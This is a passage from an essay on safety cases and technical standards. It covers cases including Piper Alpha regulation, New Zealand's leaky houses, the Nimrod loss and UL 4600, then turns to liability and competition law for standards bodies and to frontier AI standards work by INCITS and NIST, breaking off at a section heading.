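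HSE also compared the expected number of deaths on 13 installations before and after planned improvements. It fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the other ten together for about half a death a year. These figures are forecasts based on the companies' own safety cases, and some of the work was unfinished. HSE chose these 13 installations because their safety cases contained enough data, so they may not have been typical.

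It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from the regulations. The disaster had frightened the industry into acting on its own, and a 1989 regulation already required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Of the 21 companies in a survey for HSE, nine said that the safety case regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Britain also changed the regulator at about the same time as the rules, and the new rules covered every installation, so there was no comparison group. The regulations probably reduced the risk, but this evidence does not show by how much. Complying with them had cost companies £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

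HSE's contractors also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases. Workers who don't know their employer wrote the safety case are unlikely to tell the employer where it is wrong.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

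New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to make building more innovative and efficient. Barry Mosley, a former local government manager, adds that politicians wanted to reduce building costs. The code stated what a building had to achieve, for example that its outer walls had to keep out water that could cause damage. Designers could copy an officially approved solution or propose their own. If they proposed their own, somebody had to judge whether it would work.

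Many of the new houses leaked. The NZ Herald blames untreated timber frames and new types of cladding that other countries had accredited but did badly in New Zealand's wet weather. Builders were not used to the new materials, and councils and industry supervisors didn't watch them closely enough. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the liability at NZ$11.3 billion, and notes that many people see the episode as a classic example of how not to regulate by performance.

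An article in Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code by saying that not one leaky building complied with it. This is nearly true by definition, since the code prohibits walls that let in damaging water. But the rule could protect a buyer only if somebody predicted the leak before the builder finished the house. An inspector can test an air tank in half an hour by filling it with water and raising the pressure, while a timber frame may take years to rot. The same article says that the original approved solution for exterior walls covered three types of cladding only nominally and did not effectively cover windows. Beyond those simple cases, much depended on the skill of the designer and of whoever checked the design.

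Regulatory Toolkit's *Leaky and Weathertight homes* summarises a paper that identified failures of accountability at three levels. A related summary, *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, describes weak feedback from local authorities and no clear responsibility for finding and analysing failures. Suppose 50 councils each hear about four leaking houses with the same cladding (the numbers are invented). Each council may reasonably blame careless builders. An official who saw all 200 reports would suspect the cladding, but nobody will see them all unless it is somebody's job to collect them. Peter Mumford explores whether officials would have noticed the weaknesses earlier if they had treated the new regime as an experiment.

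The national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, had reviewed the work of at least one council, North Shore City, which complained in court that the authority had approved its inspection processes in 1995 but criticised them in 2003. New Zealand's Supreme Court rejected that claim in a split decision, and the authority carried little or no legal liability for the crisis, according to Mondaq's *The BIA and leaky buildings* (2012). The authority therefore had little financial reason to look for a national pattern, although it was the organisation best placed to notice one.

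### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Engineers had created the danger in stages, by fitting a hot-air duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

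The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

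BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable. The safety case formally had every part it needed, including an independent reviewer, but that reviewer, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

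Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. A long record is evidence, and MOD (2007) guidance lists historical information among the kinds a safety case can use, but it is weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen. A hypothetical fleet of 20 aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year would fly 300,000 hours in 30 years. If there were no fires in that time, the formula that gives 275 million miles for driverless cars would show with 95% confidence only that fires happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The fleet flies 10,000 hours a year, so the chance of a fire in the next year could still be nearly 10%.

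Even that calculation holds only if the aircraft and their use stay the same. The Nimrod's early flights provided no evidence about refuelling equipment that engineers fitted later. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have corrected the assumption. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that none of those at the Nimrods' home base helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He also said that military safety cases in general were too long, that outside consultants wrote many of them, and that auditors checked the process instead of the content. Cullen had heard similar complaints during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where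 a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them not to assume safety. He wanted them to be short and written by the armed forces or the regulator, with a major role for maintenance and flight crews. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases. It did create an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. That seems the more important reform, because QinetiQ had not read the reports and a new name would not have changed that.

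### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The idea came from an event that the standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories held in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Philip Koopman of the safety company Edge Case Research led the technical work. A panel of 31 people then reviewed the text, received hundreds of comments and voted to approve it. The panel's members came from an insurer, a consumer group, universities, the US Department of Transportation and companies such as Uber, Nissan and Intel, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

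Underwriters Laboratories published the standard on 1 April 2020, less than two years after that event. The EU's quality management standard for AI, which covers a more familiar subject, took about three years from request to adoption. The UL panel probably worked faster partly because it didn't have to choose a technology or decide how safe a vehicle must be. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) said in its press release that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

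The standard tells developers what a safety case must cover. Each requirement comes with a list of prompts, which are hazards, mistakes and conditions for the developer to consider. The prompts have four grades, from mandatory to recommended. One prompt concerns lightning striking a moving vehicle, and another concerns pieces of black tyre on fresh black tarmac, which a camera may fail to detect.

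A developer can leave out subjects that don't apply to its vehicle, but an assessor can go through the list and ask about anything missing. A developer therefore can't easily overlook a danger the industry already knows about. Such a list would have been useful for the air tank, whose argument omitted bad welds. A list can't include dangers nobody has thought of yet, and the standard's scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

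The standard also requires particular evidence for some claims. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft that went to a vote. A developer that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well must report how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. Either figure alone could mislead. For example, a vehicle that detects obstacles everywhere would never miss a pedestrian, but it would keep braking for no reason. The standard leaves the developer to justify how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

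The panel had good reasons not to set a pass mark. Developers had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, and nobody could have driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to check a limit on deaths. ISO 21448 also leaves the acceptable level of risk to developers. But *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case then gets to define "safe". One company could promise fewer deaths than the average driver causes, and another could promise fewer than sober, attentive drivers cause. Both could conform to UL 4600, though the second promise is much harder to keep.

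A legislature can supply the missing limit. A US bill would require a safety case showing that automated trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones, and UL Standards and Engagement suggests that manufacturers could use UL 4600 to write the case.

Review under UL 4600 is weaker than in the North Sea. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor must be independent of the development team but can work for the same company. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside assessor, but they don't have to do so, publish the safety case, or announce that they follow the standard. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether companies that follow UL 4600 have fewer crashes.

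### What a reviewer needs

In all four cases, somebody other than the developer was supposed to check its work:

| | Reviewer | Power to refuse | Access to evidence | Response to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea platforms | Specialists at HSE | Could make operation illegal | Safety case and inspections | Resubmission every three years, until a reform in 2005 |
| New Zealand houses | Mainly local councils | Could reject a design | Little evidence on how new walls would last | Weak feedback on failures |
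| Nimrod | QinetiQ | Could withhold approval | Reports that it didn't read | No effective review after the 2004 rupture |
| UL 4600 | Assessor, possibly an employee | Could find that the case doesn't conform | Full safety case | Updates to the standard every year or two |

A reviewer needs enough knowledge to notice what the argument in a safety case leaves out, and enough independence to point it out. Reviewers with both are expensive to employ. HSE had to assess 216 safety cases for existing installations in two years, and made this its offshore division's highest priority. A regulator that can't afford such reviewers may do better with simpler rules, because a badly reviewed safety case gives people false confidence.

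The power to refuse works only if refusal affects something the developer cares about. The owner of the drilling rig gave up the British market because HSE could have made it illegal to operate the rig there. An assessor under UL 4600 can report that a safety case fails to meet the standard, but that alone doesn't keep a vehicle off the road. If the assessor works for the developer, a manager may also be able to overrule the finding.

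Reviewers need access to unfavourable evidence too. The Nimrod's reviewers could have read the reports, but at the handover meetings BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work. A count of open hazards on the first page would have made that impression harder to give. In New Zealand, by contrast, some of the evidence did not exist yet. A council could have asked for trials of the new claddings in local weather, or approved them for only a few houses at first.

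Even a good review becomes outdated, so someone must be responsible for reopening the safety case when something unexpected happens. Cullen said in a 2018 speech that warning signs very often come before major accidents. If reviews happen only every three years, a warning sign can go unexamined for most of that time. It would be safer to decide in advance which events require an immediate review, such as a ruptured duct or a tank that cracks after 5,000 fillings. Updates to UL 4600 can also add prompts when one company's accident reveals a danger that others have overlooked.

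### What fixed rules would have caught

*Offshore Engineer* warns that a company can obey a prescriptive rule and then stop thinking about the danger. The rule also can't cover a hazard found on only one platform. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* reports that after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, critics wanted the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore rules with something closer to the British system. The Piper Alpha disaster had also happened under prescriptive rules, but neither disaster shows that a safety case would have prevented it.

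Fixed rules might have prevented much of the damage in two of these cases. The Nimrod's design would have broken a rule that no fuel may collect near an unprotected hot pipe, and an inspector could have checked this without reading a safety case. A rule requiring treated timber would not have stopped New Zealand's walls from leaking, but it would have slowed the rot. Engineers already understood both dangers. When a committee knows of a cheap precaution that works in almost every design, it has little reason to let each developer argue about it.

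The British offshore system kept some rules of this kind, including the requirement for emergency shutdown valves. In 1995 HSE still complained that operators lacked meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detection, while many managers feared a return to prescription. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, accused companies of dismissing specific targets as "old-fashioned" and using goal-setting to keep their discretion. That discretion is useful to a company with an unusual platform and a good argument, but it also helps a company with a bad argument, especially if the regulator has to prove from scratch each time that a fire detector is too slow.

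## How liability and competition law shape the text

An operator that wants discretion from its regulator may still prefer a fixed rule in a lawsuit, because it can show the jury that it followed the rule. If it broke the rule, the plaintiff can use that as evidence against it. Lawsuits therefore give companies a reason besides cost to care whether a requirement contains a "shall", a number or a list of hazards.

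### How a standard enters a lawsuit

Suppose a compressed-air tank bursts in the United States and injures a mechanic. To win a negligence case, the mechanic has to prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. The manufacturer will tell the jury if the tank met the industry standard, and the mechanic's lawyer will tell them if it didn't. The Supreme Court of Alabama explained in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990) that either fact counts as evidence, but that the jury must weigh it with everything else, so compliance is seldom a complete defence.

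One reason is that a whole industry can be careless. In the classic case, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were taking coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A radio station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter, some after hearing that morning's forecast or something like it. The radios on the two tugs were the crew's own and didn't work. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable in a 1932 opinion, which Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* reproduces.

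Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must have the last word on what care requires. He found no general custom in the case, in a passage excerpted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, although lawyers often cite it as one in which an entire industry's custom was negligent. One company supplied its tugs with radios while the rest relied on their crews to provide them, and Hand concluded that the one company was right and the others "too slack". A careful company's practice can therefore become evidence against its competitors. If one AI developer tests for a danger that the standard leaves out, someone injured by another developer's system can ask why that developer didn't test for it too.

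Later courts have applied the same reasoning to formal standards. In 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin quoted an earlier ruling that even these standards are "not dispositive" of negligence. Medicine is one exception. Heidt (2010) explains in *Damned for Their Judgment* that juries must usually judge doctors by their profession's own standard of care, partly because judges fear that jurors will mistake a bad outcome for negligence.

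### What a company wants from the wording

An invented example shows why companies may disagree about a clear rule. A manufacturer faces ten lawsuits a year, each for $1 million. Without a clear standard it loses half of them, so it expects to pay $5 million. With one, it would lose 30% of the cases in which its product complied and 80% of those in which it didn't. If its product complied in a share *q* of the cases, it expects to pay, in millions of dollars,

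10 × [0.3*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)] = 8 − 5*q*

This is less than $5 million if *q* is above 60%. If complying also costs $1 million a year, *q* has to be above 80%. The rule benefits a manufacturer that is confident of complying and hurts one that often fails to comply. A large company with a compliance department might therefore ask for a "shall" that a smaller competitor resists.

Numerical requirements make both compliance and failure to comply easier to prove. If the standard requires a wall 6 mm thick, the mechanic's lawyer needs only a gauge to show that the wall was 5.8 mm. If it requires "adequate" thickness, both sides have to hire experts. A "should" probably helps either side less than a requirement does, which may appeal to a company that isn't sure it will comply.

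Written hazard lists also create legal risk. A developer that works through the prompts in UL 4600, the safety standard for driverless vehicles, records many dangers and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. After a crash, the developer's lawyers can use that record to show how careful it was, but the plaintiff's lawyers can use it to show that the developer knew about the danger and sold the vehicle anyway.

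These incentives are plausible, but there is little evidence that they have changed the wording of particular requirements. Heidt argues that the threat of liability distorts standards, but the argument rests on verdicts and reasoning about incentives, not minutes or drafts that show a committee weakening a "shall" or deleting a hazard because of lawsuits. Technical doubts often explain the same choices, such as the lack of a maximum crash rate in UL 4600.

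The effects on the organisations that publish standards are better documented, because injured people have sued them too.

### Suing the organisation that wrote the standard

The National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI), a trade association, published "suggested minimum standards" for home swimming pools, including the dimensions a pool needed for each class of diving board. In May 1988 Kenneth Halpern dived into a pool in Mobile, Alabama, that met these standards, broke his neck and later died. His estate sued NSPI because its standards permitted a diving board on a pool of that size.

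The Alabama court ruled in 1990 that the case could go ahead. It held that NSPI had no duty to write standards, but had to take reasonable care once it chose to write them. This follows a general principle of American law that a person who volunteers to protect others must do it carefully. Halpern had never heard of the standards, but the court said NSPI could still be liable if the builder had relied on them. The judges cited the standards' own wording as evidence that NSPI could foresee harm to people like Halpern. The standards mentioned the needs of the consumer, named safety as a basic consideration and required a permanent label on every pool.

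Ten years later, in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith*, an appeals court in Washington state upheld an $11 million award to another injured diver, with NSPI responsible for 60% of it. Writing for the court, Schultheis (2000) noted that NSPI's standards had permitted a particular jump board on this type of pool. In the early 1970s, a study commissioned by NSPI had shown that tall, athletic young men risked serious injury with that combination, but NSPI did not ban it. The study became important evidence against NSPI. A developer's list of hazards might be used in the same way.

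Heidt objects that the jury saw the injured diver but none of the people whom a different standard might have harmed. According to expert testimony, a pool would have to be more than 22 feet deep to remove all risk of a diver hitting the bottom. Such a pool would be more expensive, and more people might drown in it. Hindsight makes the problem worse. In experiments that Heidt cites, people gave certain events a probability of 33.8% before they knew the outcome, while people who knew the events had happened gave 57.2%. Heidt's objection is a good argument against letting juries choose the depth of pools, but it is weaker in Meneely's case, because NSPI could have banned one board without making any pool deeper.

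The blood bank cases involved a harder choice. According to the court's syllabus in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1996), William Snyder had heart surgery in August 1984 and learned in 1987 that he had contracted AIDS from a transfusion. No approved test for HIV existed at the time of the surgery. Blood banks could have tested donors for signs of hepatitis B, which many people with HIV also had, but the association's standards didn't require this.

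According to Heidt, the association did not recommend the test because it would have wrongly excluded about half a million donors, and because the Food and Drug Administration and the American Red Cross did not recommend it then either. Later evidence suggested that the test would have prevented about 21% of HIV infections from transfusions. The New Jersey court upheld a jury's verdict against the association. In 1999 a California court considered similar claims about the same association's standards and found that the association owed the patient no duty of care (Reed Smith, 2000).

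American courts have been divided on the question for decades:

| Case | Subject of the standard | Duty to the injured person? |
|---|---|---|
| Beasock (New York, 1985) | Tyres and rims | No |
| Meyers (New Jersey, 1987) | Swimming pools | No |
| King (Alabama, 1990) | Swimming pools | Yes |
| Prudential (federal court in Florida, 1994) | Plywood | Yes |
| Snyder (New Jersey, 1996) | Blood donation | Yes |
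| Grinnell (federal court in Louisiana, 1999) | Fire protection | No |
| N.N.V. (California, 1999) | Blood donation | No |
| Meneely (Washington, 2000) | Swimming pools | Yes |

Courts that found no duty often stressed that the organisation didn't control the companies. According to vLex's *Trade Association Tort Liability*, the association in the tyre case neither monitored nor required the use of its standards. The Meyers court added that pool builders knew the standards came from a survey of members, so they had no reason to substitute the standards for their own judgement. The Alabama court rejected this reasoning and held that an organisation could owe a duty of care even if its standards were voluntary and it had no power over its members. The Meyers case also differed because the plaintiff had dived from the side of a pool and complained about missing warnings, not the pool's dimensions.

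The law firm Venable (2009) advises that an association's liability may increase when it exerts control over its members. Its clearest example is the blood banks' association, which also inspected and accredited blood banks. Courts have usually held that certifiers owe a duty of care. One such certifier was the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal on a pair of shoes. An organisation that checks whether companies follow its standards may therefore be easier to sue than one that only publishes them. That risk discourages the kind of follow-up that might have revealed New Zealand's leaking houses sooner.

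### Disclaimers and other precautions

NSPI filed for bankruptcy after the Meneely judgment. It filed again in August 2002 to avoid defending several more claims about its standards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. By that autumn it faced more than $50 million in damages. Heidt notes that the usual insurance policies for associations don't cover bodily injury. NSPI emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under a new name and set up a separate organisation to write standards, perhaps partly to protect its other work from lawsuits.

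Standards organisations also print disclaimers. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, tells readers that it has no power to enforce compliance with its standards, does not undertake to do so, and does not test or certify products. The disclaimer closely matches the reasons courts have given for finding no duty. In the Louisiana case, the judge declined to hold the association liable partly because it had no control over whether anyone used its standards. Its lawyers probably chose the wording with such rulings in mind.

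A disclaimer offers less protection against someone who has never seen it, such as a person diving into a pool. NSPI called its standards "suggested" and allowed builders to vary equipment and materials, but the Alabama court still found a duty. A cautious organisation could go further and remove the phrases the judges relied on, such as those about consumers' needs and the label on each pool. This would not change any technical requirement, but the label told buyers something useful.

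A standards organisation could also let each company choose its own limits, because a jury can't blame the organisation for a limit it never set. The EU's quality management standard for AI, EN 18286, leaves test limits to the provider, but the variety of AI systems is enough to explain that choice without any concern about liability.

Heidt predicts a subtler distortion, in which standards writers give too much weight to injuries whose victims can sue and too little to harm spread across many people. After the Snyder verdict, a blood bank association might exclude too many donors, because a patient harmed by a general blood shortage can't easily show who caused it. An organisation may also hesitate to improve a standard if lawyers can present the new edition as an admission that the old one was inadequate. But the threat of liability could speed up a revision, especially after a study like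 NSPI's.

Standards organisations face a harsher liability rule than government agencies. If a US agency had chosen the same pool dimensions, its immunity for policy judgements would have protected it. Heidt proposes that courts either dismiss negligence claims against private standards organisations or require proof of bad faith. An unexplained failure to follow ANSI's procedures would be one sign of bad faith.

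The second proposal would protect honest mistakes about difficult trade-offs, but the suggested test is too easy to pass. NSPI followed ANSI's procedures, yet its standards still allowed a combination that its own study had found dangerous. A better test would also require the organisation to have considered the evidence it held and recorded why it rejected a change. Many claims fail even without special protection, because the injured person must show that the standard influenced the product. Pool & Spa News' *Lawsuit Against APSP, S.R. Smith Dismissed* describes a case in which the builder followed a drawing on a pool liner's box and didn't claim to have consulted NSPI's standards.

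### Why competitors may meet to write standards

Competition law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit output. A product standard comes close to such an agreement, because companies that adopt it are in effect agreeing not to make certain products. But American courts allow most standards work because it helps buyers compare products and lets parts fit together. They weigh these benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They do not tolerate abuse of the process, as in the Hydrolevel case over boiler devices and the Allied Tube case over plastic conduit.

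The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 further protects standards organisations by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to their standards work. If an organisation has notified the authorities of the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the organisation, instead of the usual three times that amount. To qualify, the organisation needs open and balanced procedures much like ANSI's.

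The Act doesn't reduce damages for companies that take part and stand to gain from the standard. It also excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and unnecessary exchanges of commercial information, and it doesn't affect claims for injuries. Heidt reports that many organisations still prevent competitors from discussing patent licence fees before they adopt a standard, although such discussions could prevent expensive disputes later. Here competition law does seem to limit what committee members discuss. This may affect the text too, because members who don't know the price of a patented method can't easily judge whether to require it.

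On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported that month. The plaintiffs will presumably have to show an actual agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion independently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

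A committee that only standardises how to report test results runs little risk of a competition claim. Forbidding the release of a model until it passes a test is closer to limiting output, even if the committee has good safety reasons. The companies' lawyers may therefore be more comfortable with a common test than with a common rule about when to withhold a model, though this is conjecture. A company could cite competition law sincerely or as an excuse to avoid a strict rule.

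### When a standard is part of EU law

European courts have dealt with standards mainly because harmonised standards have legal effects. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using stone from Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the stone made it swell and crack the building. The builder sued, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

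In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard. A private organisation had written it, but the Commission had requested it and cited it in the *Official Journal*, so it was part of EU law. The court also ruled that the legal presumption in favour of products that follow the standard didn't bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit to sell. A company in a contract dispute therefore can't rely on a harmonised standard as a complete defence.

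The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that since the ruling it had revised its template for requesting standards, written guidance for the officials who check them, and begun citing them in the part of the *Official Journal* reserved for legislation. It is still improving its reviews, partly to avoid legal challenges. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

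These reviews have changed drafts, including that of the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. This is better evidence of legal pressure on the text than the American injury cases offer, although EU law already required the Commission to assess standards before 2016. The Commission needs to be able to defend its own decisions, which pushes drafters towards precise wording that follows the Act.

The second judgment arose when two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, because people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them. The ruling lets parents and small companies check what a standard requires, but it may reduce standards bodies' income from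 sales.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it more important to know what a standard requires. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that it was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

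Complying doesn't create a matching presumption that a product is free of defects. But departing from a harmonised standard doesn't automatically trigger the presumption of a defect, because such standards are voluntary. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so for almost a year people injured by high-risk systems can use the new directive but can't base the presumption on those rules.

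The directive may also affect how companies view hazard lists. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That is very difficult if a published standard already describes the danger. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the test plans and incident records that EN 18286 requires. A company might respond by keeping fewer records, but then it would have less evidence that its product was safe. If it refuses to disclose the evidence it has, the court must presume that the product was defective.

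The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. Loan applicants whom a bank's AI system rejected because of their ethnicity would have to sue under other laws.

### Legal protection for certified AI developers

Some people want to go further and give developers legal protection if they follow an approved standard. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed that private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, who would then have some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. There are precedents in other fields. A 2002 US law lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism technologies, and Heidt describes how the department used it to approve a security association's standards. The approval limited the association's liability in the event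 of a terrorist attack and barred some claims against organisations that used the standards. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised framework.

Such protection would give developers a stronger reason to adopt standards. Developers would also know in advance what they have to do, instead of learning it from a jury judging with hindsight. An outside certifier might find problems before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterwards.

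The main argument against it, which Hand made about the tugs, is that a whole industry can fall behind. A certified developer may follow a standard that the industry has allowed to become outdated. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) argues that a standard for AI audits written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. ChatGPT's underlying models and the ways people could use it changed faster than that. The paper proposes a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods and examines how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product.

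Full immunity would also weaken the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a certified developer finds that a $2 million precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm. It would take the precaution if it had to pay for the harm, but if its certificate protected it, it would save money by doing nothing, and the people who got hurt would bear the cost. Companies would also have much more to gain from weakening the standard in committee, because they could defend themselves in court by pointing out that the standard didn't require a precaution. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would be a poor basis for immunity, because it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

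A more limited version could avoid some of these problems. The law could treat certification as evidence of reasonable care that an injured person may rebut, and restrict the protection to dangers the standard covers. The protection could also expire quickly. Ohio's law gives companies a year to adapt when the framework they follow changes, though that may be too long for AI.

A legislature could also withdraw protection from a developer that, like NSPI with the jump board, knew about a serious danger and ignored it. But a developer could then keep its protection by not looking for dangers. To prevent this, the exception would have to include dangers that a careful developer would have found, and a jury would again have to decide what reasonable care required.

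## The frontier AI standards now being written

A law can protect or punish AI developers according to a standard only if one exists that covers the relevant danger. Several groups are now trying to write such standards for frontier AI, from a formal standards committee to an organisation that the developers plan to run themselves. The same companies are involved in many of these groups. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine that the company helped to found or takes part in, including the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 and the IETF.

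### The INCITS project

In June 2026 ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a standard on managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, is running the work as project 594202x. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of the risks, and says the standard will provide a framework for every stage of managing them.

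ANSI's rules on disclosure, appeals and balance apply to INCITS, so outsiders can find out who sits on the committee, which they can't do with JTC 21. The balance rule is stricter for committees that approve safety standards. A framework about biological weapons sounds like a safety standard, but INCITS mostly writes standards for information technology. Which version of the rule the committee applies matters because only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they could easily want the same thing.

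Those companies have had ties to the project from the start. Chris Meserole, who runs their association, the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in its announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a session about it in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

ANSI gave no timetable. UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, took about two years from first idea to publication. At that pace, INCITS would finish in mid-2028. The standard would be voluntary, though a court could treat it as evidence of reasonable care and a large customer could require it in a contract.

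INCITS also runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, so its experts could later propose the framework as an international standard. SC 42's existing documents apply to AI in general. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management without setting requirements. A developer that follows both must still decide for itself how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

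### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals for standards. The project is meant to save committees time by doing some of the work before they meet. People had repeatedly told NIST that AI standards must be written quickly and must draw on many fields whose experts rarely join standards committees. Doing both is hard because a more varied committee usually takes longer to agree.

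NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes a concept paper on each, writes a draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a new project. The pilot's two topics are documentation for AI models and datasets, and a general framework for testing and evaluation.

NIST published the documentation draft at the end of July 2026 and took comments on it until 16 September. The draft contains templates for describing models and datasets so that readers can compare them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that the templates could help organisations that can't afford to develop their own.

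A zero draft saves time mainly by giving the committee a text to start from. ISO requires only an outline with a proposal, and the experts may then spend a year or more on a working draft. A good zero draft could shorten that stage considerably, and might lead the chair to skip the eight-week committee draft stage. Countries would still have to vote on the proposal, at the enquiry stage, and probably in a final ballot. NIST also took about 16 months to publish its first draft. The total time may therefore not fall much, even if the committee spends less.

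The project makes taking part cheaper, because a charity or a university lecturer can email NIST without joining a national body or travelling to Sydney. NIST also invites organisations to hold listening sessions. But large companies can still comment more thoroughly than anyone else, and the Frontier Model Forum responded to the outline on testing as early as September 2025.

NIST decides which comments to accept, so a zero draft doesn't represent a consensus. A company that fails to persuade NIST can raise the same objection in the committee, and NIST expects the text will probably change there. Even so, whoever supplies the first draft has an advantage, as Microsoft did with its document format. NIST seems a safer author because it doesn't sell AI models.

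NIST's choice of topics also makes agreement easier. The documentation draft lists information that a developer should or could publish, and the testing framework will leave each organisation to set its own requirements. Committees for boilers and nanotechnology also settled these kinds of subjects first. Better documentation could show that a model is good at planning cyberattacks, but neither document would define what level of that ability is unacceptable.

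### Draft practices for benchmark tests

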